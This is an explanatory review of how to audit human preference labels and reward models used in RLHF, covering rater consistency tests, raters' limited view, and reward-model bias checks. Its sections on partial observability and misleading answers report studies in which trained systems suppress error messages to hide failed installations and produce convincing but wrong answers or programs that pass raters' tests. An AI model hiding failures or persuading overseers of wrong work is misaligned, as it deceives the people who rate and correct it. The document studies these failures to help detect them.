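*Position* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026), a paper for the machine-learning conference ICML, describes four consistency tests taken from survey research and psychology. All four require a record of which rater gave which label.

| Test | Data it needs | What a changed answer can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat the item later | The same rater and item, far enough apart that the rater has forgotten the first answer | Guessing, or no real opinion |
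| Reword it | Two versions with the same meaning | A judgement that depends on the wording |
| Swap the order | The same pair with the two answers in each position | Choosing by position, often to save effort |
| Check related items | Several items that raise the same issue | No settled view of the issue |

People may choose differently when they judge the same items again. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), people compared chatbot answers written with and without access to their personal details. Ten of them returned three days later and judged 75 of the same pairs again. They preferred the same answer 68% of the time. The rate was 74% when they had first called it "much better" and 59% when they had called it "slightly better", but the sample is so small that this difference could be chance. Such labels are noisy but still informative, since 68% agreement is what we would expect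 if people picked their favoured answer 80% of the time and the two choices were independent (0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68).

A rater who always clicks the left-hand answer will look consistent when an auditor repeats pairs in the same order, but will reverse every choice when the auditor swaps the order. A weaker check is to randomise the order and test whether raters as a group favour one position. de Langis, Walker and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing How Annotators Think*, did this with 300 raters and found no bias towards the first or second answer. However, some raters could favour the left and others the right, and their biases could cancel out in the average, so an auditor should show at least some raters the same pair in both orders.

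*Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) combined the two tests by having raters score the similarity of two answers on a five-point scale, then showing them some pairs again after a delay and in reverse order. No score changed by more than one point, but agreement between raters was modest (0.37 for overall similarity, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect). Each rater was consistent, but they did not all apply the same standard. Judging similarity may be easier than choosing a favourite.

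Small changes to the task can shift labels too. In *Annotation Sensitivity* (2023), raters marked tweets for hate speech and for offensive language. They labelled 46.6% of tweets as hate speech when that question came first and 39.3% when it came second. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues found a slight effect from changing only the wording of a question. They also cite studies in which people changed their answers because they believed the answers would train an AI system.

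A rewording test depends on both versions meaning the same thing. Ghafouri and colleagues reject pairing "accurate" with "accurate and complete" because the second adds a criterion. They accept "Rate the harmfulness of this prompt" and "How dangerous is this prompt?", but a rater might consistently believe that an insult is harmful but not dangerous. Comparing ratings of related items requires a similar judgement about what a coherent rater would say. In one of their examples, a rater gave a harm score of 100 to a request for a story about children tormenting a cat, and 6 to a more graphic version.

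The simplest test is to show raters some items twice and check whether their labels match. At 50 cents a label, repeating 5% of a 10,000-label task adds only $250 to a $5,000 budget. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend at least 15 to 20 repeats per rater. With 20 repeats, an agreement rate of 80% has a margin of error of about 18 percentage points, which is precise enough to catch someone clicking at random but not to rank careful raters.

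### Inconsistency in two datasets

Ghafouri and colleagues looked for inconsistent ratings in two existing datasets. In PRISM, people scored chatbot replies on a 100-point scale, and in PluriHarms they scored how harmful prompts were. Neither dataset was designed for repeat tests, so the researchers used software to find pairs of similar texts that the same person had rated. They called a pair inconsistent if its scores differed by at least 15 points, as they did in 19.9% of 683 pairs in PRISM and 35.7% of 673 in PluriHarms.

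They sort responses into four categories. A non-attitude is an answer from someone who has no opinion but has to give one. A constructed preference is a judgement the rater puts together on the spot from whatever stands out. A measurement artifact comes from a faulty task, confusion or inattention. A genuine preference reflects the rater's real values or tastes, though these may still be unsettled. The researchers then classified 44 cases from PRISM in which one person rated the same reply, from the same model to the same prompt, more than once and gave scores at least 15 points apart.

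| Category | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | 25 | A greeting scored 10, 50 and 100 |
| Constructed preference | 14 | A neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model, scored 87 and 54 |
| Measurement artifact | 4 | A reply that only repeated the prompt, scored 47 and 1 |
| Genuine but unsettled preference | 1 | A reply agreeing with a political statement, scored 63 and 85 |

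These cases show that large swings happen, but the two headline rates are less reliable. In PRISM, 135 of the 136 inconsistent pairs had identical prompts, but only 65 had identical replies. Someone who gives 80 to a good reply and 30 to a bad reply to the same question is not being inconsistent. The rate also depends heavily on which pairs are counted. It was 54.9% in a wider pool of about 44,000 PRISM pairs with the same similarity threshold.

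In PluriHarms, all 673 observations come from seven pairs of prompts. In four of them, the researchers judged one prompt more harmful than the other, so a careful rater should score the two differently. By the definitions in the paper's appendix, 106 of the 240 "inconsistent" observations came from raters who scored the more harmful prompt more than 15 points higher. The three pairs judged equivalent give better evidence of inconsistency. The two scores differed by more than 30 points in 16.7% of observations on those pairs, and one rater scored two versions of a request to defeat a nuclear reactor's safety systems at 100 and 0. However, a single researcher decided which prompts were equivalent.

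The researchers selected the 44 classified cases because the scores disagreed, so the cases cannot show how often people score the same reply consistently. The classification also depended partly on whether anyone could plausibly hold a stable preference about the content, so it is unsurprising that all 18 cases of generic small talk were classified as non-attitudes. Matched replies could follow different conversations, and a person who scored "You're welcome" at 100 once and 50 another time may have been scoring the advice that came before it.

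### Steadier raters and stricter verdicts

Ghafouri and colleagues also argue that inconsistency biases the labels in one direction. They grouped the PluriHarms prompts by theme, such as self-harm or privacy, and measured how much each rater's scores varied within a theme. They then divided that variation by the variation in random sets of the same rater's scores. The more consistent half of raters scored harm about 13 points higher on average than the less consistent half.

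This ratio does not measure whether a rater would give the same answer twice. A rater who gives 95 to every prompt about self-harm will look more consistent than one who gives different scores to people seeking help and people seeking methods, even if the second rater would repeat every score exactly. Some of the link between consistency and strictness may therefore come from the measure itself.

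Ghafouri and colleagues simulated panels of five raters, with a score of 50 as the dividing line, and found that removing the less consistent raters flipped the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts. Compared with panels drawn from everyone, panels drawn only from the more consistent half changed the verdict on 17 prompts, and panels drawn only from the less consistent half changed it on 11. Prompts near the line may flip whenever the panel changes, so it would help to know how many flip when half the raters are dropped at random. The result also doesn't show that the stricter verdicts are more accurate. The researchers did not retrain a reward model, and they leave open whether filtering would improve one.

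Raters' age, politics, education and other traits predicted almost none of the inconsistency, so an auditor who wants to find inconsistent raters will have to test them.

### Explaining a choice nobody made

An auditor might also ask raters why they chose an answer. *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) tested how far to trust their explanations. Fifty people each compared 20 pairs of AI answers. After half of their choices, they saw one answer on a new page, presented as the one they had selected, and were asked to give a reason. Four times per person, it was secretly the answer they had rejected. People objected to 18 of these 200 swaps, so 91% went undetected.

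In 42 of the 200 cases, people gave a reason based on the swapped text. One person had chosen an answer that explained how the planet Venus came to be associated with Lucifer. When shown the other answer, which said that Lucifer was itself a planet, they praised it as "specific and accurate". But in 69 cases, people described the answer they had really chosen, although it was no longer on the screen. Another 71 reasons were too vague to trace to either answer. An "undetected" swap is therefore one that the person did not object to but may have noticed. Nine participants who had not objected to any swap described the trick in a questionnaire afterwards.

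The study gives auditors good reason to distrust raters' explanations. If people can sincerely justify a choice they did not make, a rater who claims to have chosen an answer for its accuracy may have chosen it for its tone. An auditor can treat the explanation as a hypothesis and test it with a counterfactual pair.

The study does not show that the first choice was unstable or badly made. Participants did not have to choose again, and the page showed only one answer, so they had to spot the swap from memory. A person can compare two unfamiliar texts sensibly and soon forget which was which. In ordinary labelling, the dataset also records the original click, which the swap did not affect. Wu leaves repeat tests of the choices to future work and separately examines how reversed labels affect a reward model.

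### Noise models and attention checks

Ghafouri and colleagues argue that a developer should discard non-attitudes, repair faulty questions, and keep weak but real preferences. One objection is that richer noise models can handle all these cases, for example by giving each rater and each item its own parameters. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that such models exist, and that someone who picks A in 75% of contexts may have a weak preference worth learning from. But someone who reacts to wording could also pick A 75% of the time, and a noise model does not distinguish between the two.

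The reply is partly right, because a model that represents wavering can make good use of repeated labels. But without repeats, no model can distinguish 100 unsure raters who happen to split 70 to 30 from 70 raters firmly on one side and 30 firmly on the other, since both groups produce the same votes.

Better attention checks would not eliminate inconsistent labels, according to Ghafouri and colleagues, because inconsistency persists among raters who pass such checks and varies with content and wording. Attention still matters, and an auditor can observe some of it directly. De Langis and colleagues blurred the text so that raters had to move the mouse over words to read them. Raters who agreed with each other re-read more often, while those who disagreed more often went back and forth between the two answers. When raters have not labeled the same item twice, that back-and-forth is a rough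 sign of hesitation.

Ghafouri and colleagues concede that nobody knows how common these problems are across other datasets, or how much they affect the finished model.

Raters' preferences might also shift together. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) proposes that people under sustained stress, such as from reading distressing material, come to favour answers that offer immediate and unconditional emotional support. If a fifth of the labels came from raters in this state, and it raised their chance of choosing such an answer by 15 percentage points, the overall rate would rise by three points, however many labels were collected. These figures are illustrative, and the idea is untested. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk propose a pilot study, but it would check only whether they can measure this style in chatbot answers, and they say it could not show that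 stress caused it. An auditor with access to raters could try a more direct test by having them judge the same pairs of answers before and after a distressing batch.

### Mistakes that stay the same

Erin and Farid each label 20 pairs of answers, then label the same pairs again a week later. In every pair, the confident answer is wrong and the hesitant one is right. Erin wavers, and has a 70% chance of choosing correctly each time. Farid trusts confident answers and always picks them.

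| Rater | Correct on the first pass | Same choice on the second pass |
|---|---|---|
| Erin | About 14 of 20 | About 12 of 20 |
| Farid | 0 of 20 | 20 of 20 |

Farid passes the repeat test perfectly. He would also pass if the order were swapped or the question reworded, and he would choose the same way on other pairs of this kind.

Ghafouri and colleagues suggest giving more weight to labels from consistent raters, but here that would make the reward worse. With equal weights, the wrong answer gets an average of 1.3 votes to 0.7, and its fitted reward is 0.62 higher. If the auditor weights each rater by how often they repeat their choices, Erin counts for 0.58 and Farid for 1. The wrong answer then gets 1.17 weighted votes to 0.41, and the gap grows to 1.06.

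The auditor could expose Farid's reliance on tone by rewriting each pair so that the right answer sounds confident, which would make him switch. But the switch counts as a failed consistency test only if the auditor has already decided that tone should not affect the choice. If Farid believed that Sydney was the capital of Australia, he would choose that answer in any tone, and the auditor would need a reference judgement, such as one based on an atlas, to find the error.

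Erin may appear inconsistent because she looked up some answers during the week and corrected herself. Where the right answers are known, the auditor should check whether her changes go from wrong to right before giving her labels less weight.

A rater can also misread the criterion in the same way every time. One rater may take "helpful" to mean informative and another may take it to mean emotionally supportive, so each labels consistently but judges a different quality. Ghafouri and colleagues therefore describe consistency as necessary but not sufficient for a valid label. To find a misread criterion, they recommend interviewing raters about how they understand it, or testing statistically whether particular items work differently for different groups.

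Comparing raters with each other can also miss some habits, because many raters share them. De Langis and colleagues found that people often skip the end of an answer, especially one they go on to reject. Raters who agreed with each other had read about the same share of the words as raters who disagreed (58% and 57%). If an answer's only error is in its last paragraph, a rater may miss it every time they see the answer, and other raters may miss it too. De Langis and colleagues suggest asking raters comprehension questions about the end of each answer.

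## When raters cannot see or check enough

A rater may read two answers in full and still be unable to tell which is right. Some raters see only a record of what an AI system did, and others have a few minutes to check work that would take an hour to check properly. Even if they are sincere and perfectly consistent, the reward model will learn to give high scores to whatever looks good under those conditions.

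### Raters who see only the log

*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote et al., 2024) studies raters who see only part of what happened. In its main example, an AI assistant installs a graphics driver and then tries to install CUDA, a software package that needs the driver. The rater sees only a log. The assistant can install CUDA normally, in which case the log shows either success or an error, or it can install CUDA with error messages suppressed. If the installation fails with errors suppressed, the log looks exactly as it would if the assistant had installed the driver and stopped.

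Suppose the rater values the driver at 1, CUDA at 10, an open failure at −5 and a hidden failure at −6. The CUDA installation works half the time. A normal attempt is then worth 1 + 0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 5 = 3.5 on average, and an attempt with errors suppressed is worth 3, so the assistant should leave the error messages on.

When the log doesn't mention CUDA, the rater has to guess what happened. If they think a hidden failure and an early stop are equally likely, they value the log at 1 − 0.5 × 6 = −2, compared with 1 − 5 = −4 for a log that shows an error. A hidden failure therefore gets a better rating than a visible one, and suppressing errors appears to be worth 4.5 on average, against 3.5 for the normal attempt. The learned reward is higher for hiding errors, even though the rater likes hidden failures least. To prevent this, the rater would have to be more than 5/6 sure that a missing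 message meant a hidden failure.

Lang and colleagues call this deceptive inflation, because the system makes the rater overestimate its performance. The rater's guess of even odds may be sensible, but the learner wrongly assumes that the rater saw everything.

A suspicious rater causes a different problem. In another example, the assistant installs Python and can then try to install NumPy, a mathematics library. Success is worth 5, failure is worth −1, and the usual log reports only failures. A longer log also reports success, but the rater dislikes the extra text, which reduces the value of a success by 1. With even odds of success, an attempt is worth 2 on average with the usual log and 1.5 with the longer one. But if the rater thinks there is only a 10% chance that a silent log means success, a success with the usual log is credited with 0.5 instead of 5. The learned reward is then higher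 for the longer log. Lang and colleagues call this overjustification, giving up real value to make good work visible.

A rater who trusts the assistant too much is no better off. If they are 90% sure that silence means success, skipping NumPy appears to be worth 4.5, more than any real attempt.

Lang and colleagues proved that when the same events always produce the same log and the learned reward ranks some other policy above the truly best one, the policy it ranks highest shows deceptive inflation, overjustification or both. The theorem does not establish how much harm either fault does.

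### Modelling what the rater saw

If a reward learner knows what raters believed they saw, it can interpret their ratings as judgments of that behavior. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) describes an early experiment in which people watched videos of a simulated robot hand and sometimes thought it was grasping a ball when it was only in front of the ball. If the learner had known this, it could have interpreted their approval as approval of grasping the ball.

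In the NumPy example, this kind of correction recovers the true reward. The suspicious rater values a silent log at 0.5 more than Python alone. Other logs show that stopping early adds nothing, so a learner given the rater's 10% belief can calculate that success is worth 0.5/0.1 = 5.

The CUDA example is harder because a successful installation produces the same log whether or not the assistant suppressed errors, so the rater can only give an average of the values of the two cases. If the rater thinks both are equally likely, a rating of 10 fits the true values, which are 10 for each case, but it also fits 0 for a normal success and 20 for a success with errors suppressed. A system trained on the second pair of values would suppress errors. More ratings of the same logs could not rule out that pair, but showing the rater the commands behind a few successful installations could.

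In general, let G list the true total reward of every possible course of events, and let B hold the rater's beliefs, with one row of probabilities for each possible log. The ratings depend only on B·G. The learner can therefore recover G only up to a constant and any change G′ for which

B·G′ = 0

provided that some reward function could produce G′. Lang and colleagues call the set of such changes the ambiguity. When it contains only zero, the ratings determine the true totals, and a small mistake about the rater's beliefs causes only a small error in them.

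Lang and colleagues simulated four versions of the two examples. Ordinary reward learning did not find the best policy in any of them. A learner that knew the rater's beliefs found it in three, although in one of those the ambiguity remained and the researchers attributed the success to luck. In the fourth, the CUDA case with the numbers above, the learner still suppressed errors.

Raters don't assign probabilities to every possible sequence of events, so nobody could write down B for a complex task. Lang and Forré suggest modelling beliefs about a few features instead, such as whether an answer is correct or clear. The ambiguity disappears if the rater's beliefs vary enough to cover every combination of features that can occur. But if a rater thinks that clear answers are always correct and unclear ones always wrong, we cannot tell from their ratings which quality they value. Lang and Forré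 propose using large AI models to supply the features, but their paper is purely theoretical.

### What raters believe the system can do

How a rater judges a silent log depends on how likely they think the assistant is to hide a failure. Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025) argue in *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* that beliefs about a system's abilities also affect preferences. (RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, means training a policy on people's judgements.) In their example, a car can take a short road along a cliff or a longer road away from it. The short road is better for a perfect driver but worse for one that sometimes swerves.

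In one simple model, a rater compares a safe action worth 0 with a risky action that leads to a second choice, where the right move earns 10 and the wrong move loses 10. A rater who thinks the system will choose correctly 90% of the time values the risky action at 8 and prefers it. If the trained system chooses correctly only 40% of the time, the risky action is worth −2. An auditor who saw only the label might conclude that the rater likes risk, when the rater has overestimated the system.

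Dandekar and colleagues tested this in a small simulated grid with cliffs, where the agent took a fixed share of its steps at random. With 50% random steps, the agent earned −7.36 on average if the simulated rater allowed for them and −8.45 if the rater assumed there were none. With 10% random steps, however, the agent did better when the rater wrongly assumed there were none (3.11 against 1.47).

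They also had human raters compare 15 pairs of clips from a driving simulator. Every clip showed legal driving, but one car in each pair drove faster and left less room for error. Beforehand, one group watched a video of the car driving well, another watched it drift across lanes and crash, and a third watched neither. After attention checks and balancing of the groups, 138 of the 259 participants remained in the analysis. Those who had seen the crashes preferred cautious driving more strongly than those who had seen good driving (p = 0.015), but the effect was small, and neither group differed significantly from the third.

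The analysis used only answers that people gave with extreme confidence, so the effect on ordinary labels may differ. The group that watched crashes wrote more critical comments about the car, which suggests that the video changed their beliefs about it. But watching crashes may also have made them more cautious about driving in general.

Raters can reasonably prefer caution when a driver is clumsy, but that preference becomes a mistake if their ratings are still used after the driver improves. A reward fitted to ratings of an early version may penalise manoeuvres that a later version can handle. An auditor should therefore find out which version the raters saw and what they were told about it. Dandekar and colleagues recommend telling raters about known limitations and regularly showing them how the current system behaves.

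### Convincing answers that are wrong

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether training on feedback makes a system more correct or only more convincing. They trained two small language models. One chose between two answers to questions about long stories and argued for its choice. Thirty-five people, who could consult the story, had three minutes to decide which answer was right. The other model wrote programs for difficult coding problems. Ten students had ten minutes to judge each program and could write and run their own tests. The researchers determined which outputs were correct by using answers from people without time limits for the story questions and a much larger set of tests for the programs.

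They trained the question-answering model in two ways, once with a reward model based on general chatbot preferences and once with one based on people's judgements of similar arguments. The programming model earned its reward by passing the two simplest tests, because students in a pilot study had relied on a few simple tests. Correctness barely improved in any of the three cases, but people approved more of the outputs:

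| Task and reward | Rise in approval | Wrong verdicts, before and after | Wrong outputs accepted, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, general preferences | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Questions, judgements of arguments | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Programs, two simplest tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The raters worked as hard after the models were trained as before. They used the full three minutes on the stories both times, and spent slightly longer on the programs after training. But the trained models' invented evidence was more convincing, and some of their faulty programs passed every test the students wrote.

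In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, a critique for the 2026 ICLR conference, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll found serious problems in the original paper's code. The reward model scored answers without access to the story, so it could not check whether they were correct. The model being trained received only the beginning of the story, which in more than 85% of cases was too little to determine the answer, so it could hardly learn to answer correctly.

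Chandna and colleagues repeated the training with general preferences, using full stories, a newer language model and step-by-step reasoning. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they shortened the stories again but kept the other changes, accuracy was near chance, though it no longer fell as the reward rose. They did not repeat the human study or retrain the other two models.

*Do Language Models Really Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, a version of the critique on the forum LessWrong, includes a reply from Wen's team. They say they deliberately withheld the story from the reward model because real raters cannot check a long text for every answer, and that many companies also have to shorten texts during training. The first point is fair for hurried raters, but Wen's own raters had three minutes with the story, and the reward model never saw it. The experiment is still good evidence that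 people accept more wrong answers from a system trained to persuade a judge who cannot check its answers, but it is weak evidence of how often ordinary training produces such a system.

*Machine Bullshit* (2025) also found that training on feedback raised the share of answers with a perfect rating to more than 80%, while several kinds of misleading language became more common. On a test of political neutrality, for instance, vague "weasel words" rose by about 9.8%. The figures for misleading language measure how often it appeared, not how many people believed it.

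The 2023 study of assertive wording by Hosking and colleagues involved no training, so the objections to Wen's experiment don't affect it. Crowdworkers in the study missed errors, especially in assertive texts. They marked 7.1% of the cautious texts as containing factual errors, but only 2.2% of the assertive ones. When the researchers checked a sample themselves, they found errors in 12.5% of the cautious texts and 24.6% of the assertive ones. The crowdworkers thus judged the less accurate style to be the more accurate one, although they had been instructed to check facts on Wikipedia or Google. The researchers checked only about 60 texts in each style, so their own percentages are rough.

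### Relabelling under better conditions

An auditor can check preference labels in the same way, by having reviewers rejudge a random sample of comparisons with whatever the raters lacked, such as sources, tools, expertise or time. The reviewers should not see the original labels. The auditor then counts how many verdicts changed and in which direction.

Suppose raters judge 200 pairs of answers, where one answer in each pair is more confident than the other, and they prefer the more confident answer in 130 pairs. The reviewers change 30 of the 200 verdicts, 24 away from the more confident answer and 6 towards it.

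The raters change 30 of their 200 verdicts, or 15%, but people reverse some of their choices even when they judge again under the same conditions. Those reversals tend to go equally in both directions, whatever the overall split. If the 30 changes had divided evenly, the confident answer would still have won 130 times, and a model that scored only confidence would have given it the same bonus as before, ln(130/70) = 0.62. With 24 changes against the confident answer and 6 in its favor, it wins only 112 times and the bonus falls to ln(112/88) = 0.24, so more than half of the original bonus came from the conditions under which the raters worked.

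The direction of the changes matters more than their rate. Even 12 changes, a rate of only 6%, would reduce the bonus to 0.36 if all of them moved away from the confident answer. In the main example, 24 votes moved away from the confident answer and 6 moved toward it, so its share of the votes fell by 9 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 5 points. If each change were equally likely to go either way, a split at least this uneven would occur about once in 700 audits.

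Some precautions make the result easier to interpret:

- A second group should relabel the same pairs under the original conditions, to show how many verdicts change without any better information.
- Two reviewers should judge each pair separately. Careless reviewers would also move votes away from confidence, because the confident answers have 130 votes to lose and the others have only 70.
- Both groups should answer the same question. Hosking and colleagues found that people who first looked for listed errors gave overall scores that followed those errors more closely, so a checklist can change the verdict by itself.
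- The auditor should decide in advance which features to examine, because a search through twenty of them will probably turn up one lopsided split by chance.

Improving one condition at a time also helps show what the raters lacked. If extra time changes few verdicts but access to sources changes many, longer deadlines will not fix the labels. If only experts reach different verdicts, the raters lacked skill.

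Correcting the 30 labels is not enough, because the labels outside the sample are probably biased in the same direction. A developer could collect better labels for all questions of this type, or estimate the bias and subtract it. The remaining bonus of 0.24 may reflect a real preference for a confident tone, or an error that the reviewers share.

### When no better judge exists

For some questions, nobody can judge the answers more reliably than the raters. An auditor can still measure errors on questions with known answers, as long as the test recreates the raters' limits, for example by giving people three minutes and no sources. Studies in which weak models supervise strong ones make a similar substitution. Errors measured this way may not carry over to questions that nobody can check.

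An auditor can also vary the rating conditions within the available range, such as the time allowed. Suppose 70% of raters choose the more confident answer after two minutes, 64% after five and 60% after ten. The auditor still does not know which answer is right, but has some evidence that haste favours confident answers and that even the ten-minute labels may favour them too much. If the share does not change, haste is probably not the cause of the preference, though the raters may still lack information or skill.

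Sometimes the consequences of an answer reveal what a rater could not see at the time. A customer may like a shopping assistant's advice but be disappointed when the product arrives. *RLHS* (2025) proposes collecting ratings after simulating the consequences of an answer. Models trained this way received lower immediate ratings than models trained on immediate feedback, but did better on hindsight ratings and true usefulness. The feedback came from language models, so the method depends on how well those models predict consequences and how people would react.

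Raters should also be able to decline to judge a quality they cannot check, such as the accuracy of a translation from a language they don't read. The developer then at least knows which part of the reward lacks evidence.

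## Testing the reward model itself

Developers usually judge a reward model by its pairwise accuracy, the share of held-out comparisons in which it scores the rater's chosen answer higher. This figure hardly changes when many training labels are wrong. If the held-out labels contain the same errors, the model's answers count as correct when it reproduces them.

### Why accuracy misses damaged labels

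Wu, who secretly swapped people's choices to see whether they would object, also deliberately reversed training labels in a public Anthropic dataset. Wu took 160,800 comparisons of chatbot answers, reversed the labels on a random share of them, from 0 to 50%, and trained reward models on the result. Some of the models started from DeBERTa, a language model with 86 million parameters, and others from a Gemma 2 model with 2 billion. Wu tested all of them on the same 8,552 pairs, whose labels were left unchanged.

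Reversing 10% of the labels lowered the small model's accuracy by only 0.9 percentage points, and reversing 30% lowered it by 4.5. The reward margin, the average gap between the chosen and rejected answers' scores, shrank much faster. It halved when about 16% of the labels were wrong for the small model and about 33% for the larger one.

In the 70-to-30 example, reversing 10% of the votes at random changes the split to 66 to 34 and lowers the fitted gap from 0.85 to 0.66. Reversing 30% lowers the gap to 0.32. Accuracy doesn't change in either case, because it depends only on which answer is ahead, and the same answer still is.

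Changes that cancel out also don't show up in accuracy. With 10% of labels reversed, the small model ranked 11.3% of the test pairs differently. Accuracy fell by only 0.9 points, so about 6.1% of pairs must have gone from right to wrong and 5.2% from wrong to right.

Errors on close calls did the most damage. Wu again reversed 30% of the labels, choosing either the pairs with the smallest margins or those with the largest. The small model's ranking changed on 40% of test pairs when the errors fell on close calls and on 23% when they fell on clear cases. Reversing half of all labels at random, which leaves no information in them, changed the ranking on 44%. Raters probably waver most on close calls, so their real mistakes may do more harm than the same number of random ones.

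Wu then tried best-of-N selection, which generates N answers and keeps the one that the reward model scores highest. For each of 200 prompts, the damaged models selected from up to 64 answers, and a model trained on the original labels graded the selected answers. Selection by an undamaged model raised the grade by 0.335, while selection by a model trained with half its labels reversed raised it by almost nothing. Yet every damaged model's own scores for its selections kept rising as N grew. Rising scores during selection are therefore not evidence that a reward is sound, because the highest of 64 numbers will usually exceed the highest of 8 even if the numbers are random.

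Two statistical tests did detect the damage. One compared several models trained on damaged labels with several trained on the original labels, and detected even the 10% level. The other, McNemar's test, compares a single damaged model with a single undamaged one, using only the pairs that exactly one of them gets right. It detected the 10% level in 64% of comparisons and the 20% level in all of them. Both tests require a model trained on labels known to be clean, which a developer with one set of doubtful labels doesn't have. Wu's original labels were not really clean either, since researchers agreed with this dataset's raters only about 63% of the time.

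Random reversals are also a poor stand-in for systematic errors. They shrink the gap in votes between two answers but can't change which answer leads until they affect more than half of the votes. Raters who trust a confident tone shift votes toward the confident answer, both in the training labels and in held-out labels from the same raters. On questions like the 70-to-30 example, a reward model that always prefers the right answer would agree with only 30% of the held-out labels.

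Benchmarks with better labels avoid that problem but may still be poor predictors of how well the trained chatbot performs. *Reward Bias Substitution* describes a comparison by Ivison and colleagues, who trained the same chatbot separately with each of four reward models. The reward model with the highest score on the benchmark RewardBench (79.8) produced the chatbot with the lowest average score, and one that scored 73.6 produced the chatbot with the highest. However, the chatbots' averages differed by only 1.2 points, and each came from a single run.

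### Pairs that differ in one feature

A more direct test is to change one feature of an answer and see whether the score changes. Bharadwaj and colleagues built counterfactual pairs for length, structure, jargon, flattery and vagueness, using 100 questions for each. For flattery, the questions expressed an opinion, such as "Isn't modern art just lazy compared to classical techniques?" For vagueness, the questions were technical ones about language research, where a vague answer is clearly worse.

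GPT-4o wrote an answer, rewrote it to add the feature, and then rewrote that version to remove the feature. The test compares only the two rewrites, because both have the traces that rewriting leaves, such as smoother wording.

| Feature | Instruction for adding it | Instruction for removing it |
|---|---|---|
| Length | Make the answer longer and change nothing else | Make it shorter and change nothing else |
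| Structure | Make the answer more structured | The paper prints the flattery instruction here, probably by mistake |
| Jargon | Use specialist terms | Use words that a non-expert understands |
| Flattery | Agree with the user and mirror their language, within reason | Remove the agreeable language |
| Vagueness | Touch briefly on many aspects | Go deeper into one aspect at about the same length |

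Rewriting an answer to change one attribute always changes others too. Making it longer adds content, and making it vaguer removes facts. An auditor should therefore read a sample of the original and rewritten pairs before trusting the scores.

Bharadwaj and colleagues then calculated two rates over the N pairs:

skew = (1/N) Σ m

miscalibration = (1/N) Σ |m − h|

Skew is the share of pairs in which the reward model scores the version with the feature higher, and miscalibration is the share in which its preference differs from that of the majority of three human judges. An auditor needs both measures because a model can favour a feature as often as people do, but on different pairs. The four reward models favoured flattering answers about as often as people did, but disagreed with people on 40.6% of the flattery pairs.

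Across all five features, the models disagreed with the human majority on 39.4% of pairs. They preferred the longer version 60.1% of the time, compared with 33.7% for people, and the version with jargon 47.5% of the time, compared with 20.9% for people. Some of the disagreement is noise in the human verdicts, since the three judges' agreement rate ranged from 72% to 86% depending on the feature. For vagueness, the judges were the researchers, who knew what they were looking for.

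Language models are a risky substitute for the human judges. Bharadwaj and colleagues also tested three commercial models as evaluators, which chose the flattering version roughly 75–85% of the time, while people chose it about half the time. An auditor who used the models' choices as the standard could approve a reward model that favours flattery far too much.

To repair the reward models, Bharadwaj and colleagues took training pairs in which neither answer had a given feature, such as jargon, added it to the rejected answer, and trained the model to keep preferring the other one. Miscalibration fell by about 23 points for vagueness, 17 for jargon and 3 for length, but rose by about 5 for structure and 4 for flattery. Only the changes for vagueness and jargon were larger than chance could easily explain. RewardBench scores stayed almost the same.

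The increases may have occurred because the models already favoured lists about as often as people did, and flattery slightly less often, so training them against both moved them further from human judgement. An auditor should establish the direction of a bias before anyone tries to remove it. The repair also used the same kind of GPT-4o rewrites as the test, so part of the improvement may not extend to answers written by people or other models.

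### Whose error it is

Counterfactual pairs can also show where a bias came from. Suppose an auditor has 200 pairs of answers that differ only in length. Careful judges, with more time and information than the original raters had, favour the longer answer 50% of the time. Ordinary raters, working under the original labelling conditions, favour it 65% of the time. The reward model predicts that raters will choose it 80% of the time. The reward model's bias towards length is therefore 30 percentage points, of which 15 were absorbed from the raters and 15 were added by the learner.

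The raters' preference for length corresponds to a reward difference of ln(65/35) = 0.62, and the model's corresponds to ln(80/20) = 1.39. Better labels would therefore remove a little under half of the model's bonus for length.

| Careful judges | Ordinary raters | Reward model | Likely source | What to change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 65% | 65% | Raters | The labels |
| 50% | 50% | 80% | Learner | The training pairs or the starting model |
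| 50% | 65% | 80% | Both | Both |
| 65% | 65% | 65% | None, unless the careful judges share the error | Nothing yet |

The reward model's figure has to be its average predicted probability, not its skew. If raters prefer the longer answer 65 to 35 on every pair and the model learns this perfectly, it scores the longer answer 0.62 higher each time. Its skew is then 100%, even though it has added no preference for length beyond the raters' own.

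All three figures should also come from the same pairs. Bharadwaj and colleagues conclude from correlations that reward models exaggerate slight patterns in their training labels, but their rates for jargon can be read differently. People chose the version with jargon in 21% of the counterfactual pairs, and the reward models chose it in 48%. The original annotators chose the answer with jargon in 54% of the training pairs where only one answer had it. By those numbers, the models did not exaggerate the preference in the labels. But the training answers with jargon may also have been more expert, which would make 54% a reasonable preference. Only ordinary raters' verdicts on the counterfactual pairs could show which reading is right.

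Labels from another project are not an adequate substitute, because annotators' preferences can differ between datasets. *Feedback Forensics* (2025) measured how strongly annotators favoured various traits in three sets of human comparisons, on a scale where 0 means no preference. The score for verbosity was 0.34 in one set and 0.16 in another, and the score for politeness ranged from 0.01 to 0.15.

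The part that the learner adds may have come from the language model it started as. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) examines this source with controlled training experiments. The added part can also arise when the labels contain too little information. Wu's small model was trained on labels that contained no information because half of them were reversed, yet it still ranked longer answers higher, with a rank correlation of 0.39, although no rater had taught it to.

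### Finding features nobody suspected

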